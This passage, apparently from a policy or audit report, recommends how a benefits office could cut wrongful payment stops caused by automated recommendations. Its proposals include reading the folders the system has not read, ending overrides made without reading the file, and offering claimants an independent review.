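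The office could prevent many more wrongful stops without more staff. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 claims have a document that the system has not read, and these include 250 of the 300 wrong recommendations. Reading those 600 folders takes 200 hours, which leaves 50 hours, or just over a minute each, for the other 2,400 claims. If officers catch 80% of the wrong recommendations in those folders, they will prevent 200 wrongful stops instead of 60, provided that team leaders can no longer overturn a refusal without reading the file. The office should also drop the consistency score.

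The same audit should cover recommendations to continue a payment, since an officer can accept those by doing nothing. The office should then repeat the tests, because the 80% figure is only an assumption. Until the results improve, it should suspend any decision to stop a payment based on an unread folder, tell claimants how much the system influences the outcome, and offer them a fresh review by someone who has not seen the recommendation.
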